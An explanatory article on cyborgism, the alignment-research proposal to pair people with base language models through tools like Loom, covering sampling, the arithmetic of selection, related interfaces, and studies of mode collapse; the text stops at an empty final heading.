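# Cyborgism: coupling people to language models through software instead of implants

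## What cyborgism proposes

Cyborgism is a proposal for how people should use AI language models for hard intellectual work. Its proponents want a person and a model to work together so closely that they think as one mind, with the person alone directing the thinking. The person connects to the model through a screen, a keyboard and purpose-built software, without an implant. The idea came out of AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and was first intended for alignment researchers.

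Brain implants are the more familiar way to join people to AI, and some of their advocates hope that a direct link would let people keep pace with AI as it grows more capable, and so keep control of it. Cyborgism is based on the idea that software could provide much the same benefit, and could start doing so now. In *Towards a Science Exocortex*, Kevin Yager (2024) argues for a version of this idea. He suggests that a fast, ordinary computer interface may be enough, because people who practise long enough with a tool come to treat it as an extension of the body. Yager offers this as a conjecture and has no measurements to support it.

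Connor Leahy coined the word "cyborgism" at Conjecture, an alignment research company, and he and his colleague Daniel Clothiaux helped develop the idea. Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) set out the full agenda that February in *Cyborgism*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. An appendix by janus, a pseudonymous researcher, describes long sessions with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. One early reader wrote that the plan reminded them of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, but seemed more feasible for now.

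### Language models, simulators and agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. It takes in a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A simple program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and feeds the longer passage back in. Everything a language model writes comes out of this loop. In symbols, the probability of a passage of n tokens is

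P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Because every step involves a draw, the same opening can lead to quite different texts. And because every token already drawn becomes input for the next, small accidents grow. A wrong answer early in a document makes further wrong answers more likely.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of such a network into two stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to be helpful. If someone types in a question, it may answer, or it may add nine more questions, as though completing an exam paper.

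Developers turn the base model into a product through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human ratings. The result is called a tuned model. The models behind ChatGPT are tuned models, and most people have never used any other kind.

In janus's terms, a base model is a "simulator". Kees and janus define a simulator as something that predicts how the state of a system will develop, draws one outcome from that prediction, treats the outcome as the new state and repeats. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The term helps distinguish the model from the characters in its text. A base model can continue a soup recipe as readily as a story about a courtier who wants the throne, and in janus's view the desire for the throne belongs to the courtier, not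 the model.

An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that people can usefully describe as having goals, and that selects actions to reach them with little human help. Developers now turn language models into agents through post-training and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and act on the world.

### The argument

Kees and janus assume, without defending it, that one or more powerful agents will eventually disempower humanity unless people manage to coordinate against it. This could mean anything from the hijacking of our civilisation to extinction. The aim of cyborgism is therefore to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before that happens, without doing anything to bring it closer. Readers who reject the premise will have much less reason to prefer cyborgism to an ordinary AI assistant.

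"Cyborgism" argues that the leading alignment plan of early 2023 would also have helped developers build dangerous agents. OpenAI had proposed handing more and more alignment research to language models, with people mostly overseeing automated assistants. But a base model of that time lacked four things that a research assistant needs. It did not pursue goals, it could not stay coherent over long documents, it had no information about the present situation beyond its prompt, and its output varied too much to be reliable. A developer who fixed these problems would get a better assistant, but also most of the parts of a dangerous agent, which needs the same four things. Assistants could do only narrow chores until the fixes succeeded, and dangerous agents would then be close, so the period in which assistants were both powerful and safe would be short.

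The industry built agents anyway. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer models have since surpassed that. Work on agents may still bring the danger nearer, but the case for abstaining is weaker, because one alignment researcher who declines to build an assistant now delays the danger very little.

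Kees and janus argue that the same four faults are also strengths. A system with no goal will follow any line of thought, whereas an agent tends to return to its own preferences when someone tries to lead it elsewhere. A person who has spent a week on a problem cannot forget that work, but can get a fresh attempt from a model by giving it a new prompt. A model with no fixed situation will reason from false or impossible premises, and in the voice of almost anyone. Variance is a defect in a mass-market product, where the worst answers do the damage, but it helps a researcher who generates many drafts and keeps the best one. They prefer base models because, on their account, post-training weakens these strengths, partly through a loss of variety called mode collapse.

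"Cyborgism" proposes leaving the base model as it is and having a person supply the agency it lacks. It defines a cyborg as a person who operates a language model through specialised tools, knows the model well enough to predict its behaviour to some degree, and uses the tools to extend their own agency. The practical work is to design these tools and train alignment researchers to use them. The prototype is janus's Loom, an interface that shows a text as a tree of alternative continuations.

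The agenda only makes sense if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Kees and janus see some hope of this because the two fields work differently. They describe alignment research as wordy, philosophical and often disconnected from experiment, while capabilities research proceeds by trial and error with quick feedback, so a tool for thinking in prose might favour alignment. They don't rely much on this argument. They expect almost any tool to serve both fields, and they call this the weakest part of their account of the risks. They propose avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box, keeping the code closed if necessary, and shutting the project down if the risk grows too great. They also concede that the better these barriers work, the less the tools will probably help alignment research.

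A second danger is that the project's own efforts to make models more useful could easily make them more agentic. Kees and janus give the example of an engineer who wants a more accurate missile. A better shape and finer aiming help, but neither can correct for unexpected wind. The big improvement comes from an onboard computer that adjusts the course in flight, and at that point the missile has begun to steer itself. By contrast, a more accurate Wikipedia is more useful but no more agentic. The agenda needs improvements like the Wikipedia one, which Kees and janus admit are hard to think of.

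Several readers doubted that the method could speed up research much at all. Their argument was Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a model takes over a share p of the work and does it in no time, the most the whole job can speed up is

S = 1 / (1 − p).

Under Amdahl's law, the work goes twice as fast at p = 0.5 and ten times as fast at p = 0.9. Cyborgism keeps p down by design, because the person is the slow part and stays involved at every turn. One commenter said he would be very surprised by a gain of even 50 per cent. But the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks, so it doesn't cover what Kees and janus mainly hoped for, which was kinds of thinking that neither people nor models could do separately. In 2023 they had little evidence for these, and they described the support for the whole approach as largely anecdotal.

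### Who steers

Kees and janus picture thinking as a journey made up of many small mental moves. Most moves follow from how the mind works, but at certain points preferences determine the direction, and many of these small decisions add up to a purpose. In this agenda, whoever's preferences determine the direction at those points is steering. On this account, a base model makes highly structured moves but has no preferences to coordinate them. Kees and janus compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys physics the whole way, and the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop.

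Kees and janus borrow the blogger Scott Alexander's division of possible AI systems into agents, genies and oracles. If the task is to stop global warming, an agent has that goal built in and works on it without further instructions, so the machine steers throughout. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for another. The person chooses the order, and the machine steers everything involved in carrying it out. An oracle, asked how best to stop global warming, gives a plan and does nothing more, but the machine still decides which considerations to pursue and which to drop, and the person sees only the result.

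A cyborg would instead have the model write several versions of the next few sentences on the problem. The person continues one, edits another or throws them all away, then does the same again a paragraph later. The model contributes much of the thought, and the person is supposed to do all of the coordinating, according to their own preferences. Someone who asks a chatbot questions all day and accepts the answers is therefore still consulting an oracle. The post describes the person as "the only one steering", but its readers disagreed about this from the start, because a model's suggestions can also influence the person.

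Kees and janus object to the research needed to build an oracle, and leave open whether a finished oracle, which only answers questions, would be safe. A good oracle has to try to answer, whereas a base model only continues a document that begins with a question. It also has to break hard questions into parts and stay on task, know current facts, and be right nearly every time. An agent needs the same abilities, which makes the oracle look like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. A genie also needs all of an agent's skills and lacks only the long-term goals.

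### The five stages

The longer-term and more ambitious goal is a "neocortex prosthesis", a language model that works as an added part of the brain's own machinery for prediction. The reasoning is that the brain learns a predictive model of the world, that dreams and imagination come from running this model, and that it is similar in kind to a language model. The post acknowledges that it was written without a background in neuroscience and calls the similarity the most tenuous of these claims. People already use their imagination somewhat as janus uses GPT-3. They ask themselves what a particular friend would say, let ideas pour out and discard most of them, or imagine that a plan has failed and look for the reason. Kees and janus describe five stages that start from such habits and grow steadily stranger, and they warn that all of it is extremely speculative.

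1. People develop new workflows in which they use a language model the way they use their imagination, and look for the places where the model does better.
2. Designers build tools that make these workflows quicker and more natural. Loom is an early example.
3. Developers use records of such sessions to train models that fit the person better, including personalised models for individual users.
4. People share their personalised models with one another, and so connect their minds indirectly. The post's word for this is "hiveminds".
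5. Sensors add signals other than text, such as brain activity measured by EEG (electrodes on the scalp) and eye movements, and augmented-reality displays feed information back.

The first two stages needed only what already existed in 2023. The third is in tension with the rest of the argument, because a developer would want records of how skilled people steer a model to train one that steers itself. Kees and janus warn of the temptation to collect such data and automate the person's part. The fifth stage adds hardware that reads the brain, but EEG works from outside the skull, so none of the stages they list requires an implant.

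### Other ways of coupling people to models in software

Cyborgism is one of several proposals for joining human and machine thought without surgery. Like cyborgism, the "science exocortex" that Yager describes is meant to extend one person's cognition and keep the human at the centre, as the "locus of volition", but its design is nearly the reverse. An exocortex is a swarm of AI agents that all serve one scientist. Some would run experiments, while others would process data, search the literature or come up with hypotheses. The agents would send each other messages and bring only the most important ideas and decisions to the scientist.

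Yager's treatment of brainstorming shows the difference best. The agents propose ideas, question each other, combine the results at random, rank everything and show the scientist the top of the list. No human ever reads most of what they write. Yager accepts this and compares the unread part to deliberation inside a mind. In cyborgism the person does the reading and discarding, because that is how they steer. By the standard of Kees and janus, then, the scientist with an exocortex has handed over much of the steering along with the chores. The scientist can still inspect or edit the agents' messages, which are in plain language, and in early versions people would approve plans before agents carried them out. But Yager expects a growing share of the work to run unattended as trust grows. He also worries that even a low error rate at each step can add up to an intolerable one over a long chain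 of steps with no person in between, a problem cyborgism largely avoids.

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) proposes a "thought partner", a system that understands its user, that its user understands, and that shares with the user an accurate picture of the world. Collins and colleagues would build in explicit models of the user's goals, beliefs and limitations, and they doubt that more data and human feedback alone will produce a reliable partner. A programming partner, for example, would work out what the programmer is trying to achieve and what they don't yet know, and adapt its help to both. In the early stages of cyborgism, the human does nearly all the adapting, spending long hours learning how a base model behaves, while the model learns nothing lasting about its user.

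## How a person steers a model by branching and selecting

A person working in Loom may write very little, and steer mostly by choosing which of the model's continuations to keep.

In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes arriving at this routine. In the summer of 2020 the only public way to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. For hours a day janus let the model write almost without interruption, and pressed the retry button when a passage went wrong. Each retry took about 15 seconds. The first continuation was usually much worse than what the model could produce with some luck. Often several continuations of one passage seemed worth following, but the game couldn't store them.

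At first janus kept the alternatives in linked documents, and then as a tree in a drawing program. A web application later ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. According to janus, the writing then improved so sharply that they almost believed the company had switched to a stronger model, which it hadn't. One of the GPT-3 stories mentioned a "Loom of Time", and a later branch produced an operating manual for it. After getting direct access to the model, janus built a real tool and named it after the one in the story.

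### One cycle of Loom

Suppose a researcher has drafted a proposal for supervising AI systems and wants to know what is wrong with it. A plain request for criticism may not work on a base model, so the researcher creates a document that criticism would naturally follow, such as the draft formatted as a forum post with a comments heading below it. (Generating comments on drafts was one of janus's uses of GPT-3.) This document is the context and forms the root of the tree.

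The researcher then asks the model for N continuations, say five, and gets five different comments. Two miss the point, one repeats itself, and one is polite but empty. The last begins with a good objection but goes off topic after two sentences. The researcher keeps those two sentences, cuts the rest, perhaps changes a word, and asks for five more continuations from there. The abandoned comments stay in the tree as side branches, so the researcher can go back to them if the chosen one doesn't produce anything useful.

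The developer socketteer's public code repository, *loom*, lists commands to split a passage, merge it with the one before, move it to another branch, and save an edit as a new branch beside the original. One view shows a single branch as continuous prose, and another shows the tree of branches. Other programmers have since rebuilt the tool. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for that note-taking program, in which one key combination generates a set of continuations at the cursor.

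In *Cyborgism*, janus calls the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from one distribution and discarding every draw that fails a test, so that the remaining draws follow a different distribution. In Loom, the person repeatedly applies the test by hand. They can select for anything that differs between the continuations, including the direction of a story. If one continuation sets a conversation in a laboratory and another sets it in a courtroom, choosing the second makes the courtroom the setting for everything the model writes afterwards.

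When janus types something, it is usually half a sentence or a single word. They often generate text in styles they would find hard to imitate, so longer insertions would stand out. The discarded continuations are also useful, because a batch of five shows roughly what kind of document the model is predicting. If all five are jokes, the researcher learns that the context looks like the start of a joke and can rewrite it.

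Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, call a language model a "multiverse generator" because any opening implies a branching tree of texts that could follow from it. An ordinary session explores only one path through the tree. They think human imagination works in a similar way, particularly when people read and write fiction, and they built a GPT-3 writing interface to combine the two. The description suits Loom well, but it explains little about language models in particular, since a game of chess also branches at every move.

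### Temperature, length and number

A user of Loom has a few settings to choose. Temperature controls how adventurous each draw is. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program draws it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose only two tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, so the program nearly always draws the more likely token. At T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33.

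In early 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, found that temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1 worked best in Loom-style tools. Lower temperatures tended to produce repetition, and those above 1.5 produced mostly gibberish. Users who put ChatGPT's version of GPT-4 into a Loom went up to 1.2 or 1.3, because tuned models produce less varied text.

The team usually generated five to ten continuations near the start of a tree, where variety matters most, and fewer than three once they were a few levels down. If a promising thread got stuck, they raised the number or the temperature again. janus instead keeps generating until a continuation is good enough, which takes fewer than five on average but sometimes around a hundred. Their largest tree runs to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

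The length of each continuation is partly a matter of taste. A long one lets the model develop an idea, but it takes longer to read and gives the person fewer chances to intervene. Fewer, longer continuations cost less, because every request feeds the whole context through the model again. janus usually branches again within a paragraph.

Where the person branches also matters. In the middle of a stock phrase, the model may give one token a 99 per cent probability, and forcing in a different token there is likely to produce nonsense. Branches are more likely to be both different and coherent where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Reynolds and McDonell therefore propose "adaptive branching", in which the program adds branches at those points instead of at fixed intervals.

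### The arithmetic of selection

Let p be the chance that one continuation is good enough to keep. If the continuations are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of N is good enough is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1, five continuations give a 41 per cent chance of success and twenty give 88 per cent.

The number of options in a list limits how much a person can steer a model by choosing from it. In information theory, one choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among five carries at most about 2.3 bits, and a choice among a hundred at most about 6.6.

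Another formula gives the distance that selection moves the model's output. Suppose the person ranks all possible continuations in a fixed order and always keeps the best of N. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distribution of what they keep with the distribution of what the model writes unaided. It averages, over the continuations kept, the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made each one. For the best of N it comes to

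ln N − (N − 1)/N

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, provided that no two continuations tie.

This follows from giving each continuation a score u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that ranks below it. Without selection, scores are spread evenly over that range, with density 1. The score of the best of N continuations has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-N scores, ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u], where E[ln u] is −1/N.

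| Continuations read (N) | Chance of at least one keeper, if p = 0.1 | Most a choice can carry | Shift from keeping the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 41% | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 10 | 65% | 3.3 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 20 | 88% | 4.3 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 6.6 bits | 5.2 bits |

Researchers commonly overlook the condition about ties and use the formula as though it always held, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where its error grows without limit. The example works like a model that can give only two answers, each half the time. However many samples the person reads, selection can at most make the better answer certain, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at N = 100. Paragraphs of prose are seldom identical, but a reader who sorts them only into "good" and "bad" also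 creates ties, and then steers the model less than the table suggests.

All these quantities grow slowly with N. Doubling the number of continuations doubles the reading but adds at most one bit. A person who reads a hundred continuations at one point can supply at most 6.6 bits, but if they spread the same reading over twenty choices among five continuations each, they can supply up to 46. This favours janus's habit of branching often with small batches and saving large batches for passages that have to be right.

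Typing can be much more efficient than choosing. If the person inserts a word to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, that word adds about ten bits of information, as much as a choice among a thousand equally likely continuations. So the occasional single word that janus types may steer the text more than several rounds of selection. By janus's account, they could control any feature of the text, but only so much at once, which is consistent with this calculation.

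### A worked example

If a 900-word text is written in 20 steps of 45 words each, one continuation in ten might be acceptable at every step, independently of the earlier steps. A model running unattended would then have a 0.1²⁰ chance, or one in 10²⁰, of writing 20 acceptable steps in a row.

A person who selects at every step reads ten continuations, on average, to find an acceptable one. Producing a 900-word text in twenty steps therefore means reading about 200 continuations, or 9,000 words, which takes about 38 minutes at 240 words a minute. If the continuations arrive in batches of five and the person reads every batch to the end, the average rises to about 46 minutes.

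Selecting along the way catches failures early, so a bad step wastes 45 words instead of ruining the whole text. Each one-in-ten test supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Twenty of them supply about 66 bits, the amount needed to offset odds of one in 10²⁰.

### Where selection breaks down

Even in this favourable example, the person gets only 24 words of finished text per minute of reading, not counting time spent thinking about the choices. If only one continuation in a hundred is acceptable, getting the same 900 words means reading 90,000, which takes more than six hours. A faster model doesn't help, because the person still has to read every word.

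The steps also aren't independent. A good passage makes the next one more likely to be good, because the model continues in the manner of the text it is given. This may be why the stories suddenly improved when janus first compared a dozen continuations at a time. If so, the worked example is too pessimistic about a session that goes well.

The same dependence can also make the text drift, because every slightly odd sentence the person accepts makes the next one more likely to be odd. Someone who compares each continuation only with the paragraph before it may accept twenty small changes that they would have rejected as one large change. The problem was worse with GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time. On a 300-page branch, the beginning was no longer in the context, so only the person could remember where the text was supposed to be going.

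How much this matters depends on the field, and practitioners distinguish between "variance-friendly" and "variance-hostile" ones. Fiction is variance-friendly, because an unexpected turn can pass as intended and the story can continue. A scientific paper is variance-hostile, because one false claim undermines whatever depends on it. The AI Safety Camp team found that models of the time handled poetry badly, while moral philosophy, where several answers may be worth considering, could tolerate some variety, so the distinction doesn't simply separate fiction from non-fiction. The team thought technical alignment research was probably variance-hostile. This is a problem for cyborgism, which is meant to speed up that research, but they hoped it could still help with literature reviews and the choice of methods.

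A person also can't select for quality they can't judge. Suppose that in the worked example the reader recognises every good continuation but also accepts one in a hundred bad ones. About 92 per cent of the accepted steps are then good, and the chance that all twenty are good is only 18 per cent. If the reader accepts one in ten bad continuations, just over half of the accepted steps are good, and the chance that all twenty are good falls to about three in a million. Reading more continuations at each step won't fix this, because the reader can misjudge those too, and always keeping the most convincing one may mean keeping a mistake that looks right. The method therefore works best for people who already know the subject well.

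Reynolds and McDonell also warn that the user may become passive. Choosing is easier than writing, and someone who only chooses from the list may let the available options determine what they want.

The only evidence that Loom helps people think is testimony from janus, five people who tried Reynolds and McDonell's interface, and a scattering of other users. None of this testimony compares the tool with another way of working. One reader of *Cyborgism* tried Loom and found it fun but sometimes frustrating. The reply was that the public version was old and hard to use, and that better versions were private.

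### Showing the probabilities

Several tools display the probabilities of the tokens a model could have written, as well as the text it sampled. Loom can colour a passage as a heat map that shows where the model was nearly certain and where it could easily have written something else. The person can then select a token, look through the alternatives and replace it with one of them. This is an easy way to find a good branch point without reading five whole paragraphs.

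Loom's "block multiverse" view shows the tokens that could come next as blocks sized by their probability, each followed by blocks for the tokens that could come after it. Clicking on a block enlarges it to fill the view, and the person can then extend the plot from there. According to socketteer, the person can also enter a real continuation, which the program marks in black to show how probable it was under the model. The view is most useful over short stretches of text, because ten plausible tokens at each position give a thousand paths after three positions.

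A more recent tool is coloom. *First Cloth* (2026) records the first tree made with it, on 9 June 2026, which has four passages and one fork. A human wrote the opening, the base version of GPT-4 wrote two continuations, and Claude, Anthropic's tuned model, wrote the last passage. The display gives a log-probability of −1.88 (a probability of about 15 per cent) for the first word of the favourite continuation of the opening. Claude, working as an AI agent, had also written much of the tool's code that day, although coloom belongs to a tradition that is wary of agents.

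*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) also puts a tree at the centre of the screen, but it generates the branches with beam search, whereas Loom samples its branches at random. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps only the few most probable at every step, so the person may never see the improbable continuations that janus was after. The person can choose a branch, edit it, or replace a word with a related one that the program suggests.

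Spinner and colleagues also let users train the model on their own edits. One test used the sentence "After you've watched this movie, you'll be deaf", in which the model initially gave "deaf" a probability of 0.000012. After four rounds of training on the sentence, the probability was 0.32, and "deaf" had risen from 1,964th place to first. This kind of training carries a user's choices into later sessions, whereas a choice in Loom affects only the current branch. Spinner and colleagues note a risk of overfitting, which is greatest for words that already had a high probability.

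generAItor is one of the few tools of this kind with a user study, which had ten participants. Six had no background in language models and used the tool to write with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in sessions of 15 to 25 minutes. All six found it easy to use. The tree helped them spot and discard repetitive text, and the alternatives gave them new ideas. But they complained about how much they had to do by hand, and one said the model was "working against him" when he tried to steer it. Some wanted whole sentences in the tree instead of single tokens.

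The other four were computational linguists, who used larger models to study negation and bias. They liked seeing how the model divided probability among the alternatives. One pointed out that the display could mislead when many tokens were almost equally likely, because it showed only a handful of them, and asked to see something like the top 500. The study suggests that people can learn to use a tree of continuations within minutes. It had no comparison group and didn't measure writing quality, so it can't show that people write or think better with one.

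### When the model comments on the person

In all of these tools, the person selects from the model's text. *Pantheon Interface*, a LessWrong post of July 2024, presents a tool from the cyborgism project in which the model is meant to prompt the person instead. The person types their thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called "daemons" respond with comments and questions while the person keeps writing. The person can still branch by going back to an earlier thought and starting a new line of thought from there.

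The developers call Loom "LLM-centered", because the user has to adapt to the model, and Pantheon "human-centered", because the model has to adapt to the user. Pantheon picks a daemon at random unless the user asks for one by name. The daemon receives the user's thoughts so far on the current branch, but none of the earlier comments. Its instructions tell a chat model to list many possible replies and then narrow them down over several steps, and the user sees only the final choice. The model therefore does the selecting that a Loom user does by hand, so the user has much less to read.

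Pantheon's developers had wanted to use base models for the daemons, and wrote prompts that produced interesting characters. But the characters began producing nonsense as soon as they received the user's own text, whose style didn't match the prompt. The finished tool uses a base model only to predict what the user will write next. A Loom user avoids this problem by fitting their words to the document, but Pantheon was meant to spare users that work.

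The evidence here is also only testimony from developers and users. The developers say Pantheon helped them get past a blank page and keep a train of thought going, and early users reported their impressions in the comments. One user read the record of how some daemons had chosen their replies and thought many of the rejected questions were better than the ones displayed. A developer answered that they had often felt the same. The developers had told the model to prefer surprising replies because the daemons otherwise kept repeating stock responses, but this also threw out obvious but useful questions. The user decided to rewrite the selection instructions by hand.

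## Why base models were preferred, and whether they still are

janus worked almost exclusively with base models, mainly davinci and code-davinci-002 from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. *Cyborgism* gives two separate reasons for this. One is that base models write more varied text, so a person choosing among continuations has more to choose from. The other is that a base model only predicts text and has no preferences that could steer the work. Someone could accept either reason and reject the other. If developers restored all the lost variety to tuned models, the worry about steering would remain.

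### How post-training narrows output

*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, describes the loss of variety as a side effect of training on human preferences. Its examples include models that won't write unrhymed poetry and the recognisable sameness people call "ChatGPTese".

The best-known training of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with that network. They usually add a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the base model's probabilities. If the base model gives an answer y the probability P₀(y), and the second network gives it the score r(y), the ideal result of the training is

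P(y) = P₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The exponential turns small differences in score into huge differences in probability. At β = 0.1, scoring one point more than a rival answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by about 22,000. Both answers may be good, but users will almost never see the second.

The raters can narrow the output further. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favour answers to which the base model already gives a high probability, even when other answers are equally correct. If this "typicality bias" adds a term α · ln P₀(y) to the score, the exponent on P₀(y) in the formula rises from 1 to 1 + α/β. When α = β, training squares the base probabilities of equally good answers before rescaling them, much as a temperature of 0.5 does for single tokens. More ratings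 won't remove this bias, because the second network would only learn it more accurately.

Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that this method has no built-in tendency to cause collapse. The model's output can be more or less varied than the training examples, depending on the model and the data.

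### The first reports

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared the base model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model almost always replied, in nearly the same words, that the question had no single answer. It often gave one token a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The bias persisted when the prompt said the number came from a fair die.

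Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the tuned model's answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they started with the usual answer but soon became incoherent. The model gave nearly all the probability to one token, so a temperature high enough to produce sensible alternatives also produced nonsense.

janus also edited the answers partway through and let the model continue. After they inserted a sentence about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model carried on from it sensibly and then finished with exactly the same sentence as before. janus called these endings attractors and found none like them in the base model. For a Loom user this is worse than ordinary repetition, because even a rewritten branch may lead back to the same place.

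*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed text-davinci-002's mode collapse to RLHF. janus then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way, so they changed the post's title and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on top-rated model answers. The post's observations about the model still held, but they were no longer evidence of what RLHF does.

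A post from Conjecture the following spring, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried similar prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and across four prompts the base model's numbers weren't consistently more varied than text-davinci-003's. In another of janus's examples, a story's narrator kept walking out early, but davinci wrote it that way too. Commenters also noted that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong base model for comparison. This also weakens janus's post, since most of its comparisons use davinci.

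The Conjecture test measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. One commenter objected that this was the wrong measure, because a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing the embeddings of whole texts, which are lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning. One of the researchers replied that they had tried this and given up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

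### Tests on matched models

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, avoided the problem of mismatched models by comparing base models with tuned versions of themselves. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from an open recipe called Tulu, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one with direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and one with the full recipe, which includes reinforcement learning.

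They first collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from each model. The tuned models chose 7 far too often, and by a standard statistical measure their answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability of each of their moves and respond to the most likely one. A predictable player does badly against this opponent. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the larger models.

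| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model came first in both games, and the version with only supervised fine-tuning came second. Among the Tulu versions, most of the decline in rock-paper-scissors appears only with preference training. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning alone accounts for more than half of the decline, so training a model to imitate examples can also make it much more predictable.

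Their poetry contest comes closest to what people do with Loom. The base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, such as coffee and sleep. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on all four topics, which would happen about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally original. Base-model poems ranked first for pleasantness on none of the topics and for preference on one. The median base-model poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of fifteen for preference.

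*Cyborgism* describes roughly this pattern of many weak outputs and a few striking ones. But the raters' preferences were almost unrelated to originality (the rank correlation was −0.08), so the variety is useful only to someone looking for something original, as a stuck alignment researcher may well be. Sixty short poems are also weak evidence about research arguments, which have to be correct as well as original.

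### How alike the answers are

Later work covers many more models, but doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 language models. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of this convergence are unclear because developers keep their training details private.

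A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the apparent sameness comes from the answers sharing a topic and a format.

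Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, metaphors about time. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. If five answers were drawn at random from this collection, the chance that all of them used a river would be about a third. With twenty answers, it would be about 1 per cent. This calculation treats the models as one pool, but most of the rarer images came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once, so a user of another model might see fewer of them.

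Nobody has established how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that predicts human writing well should use it often.

### Recovering variety by prompting

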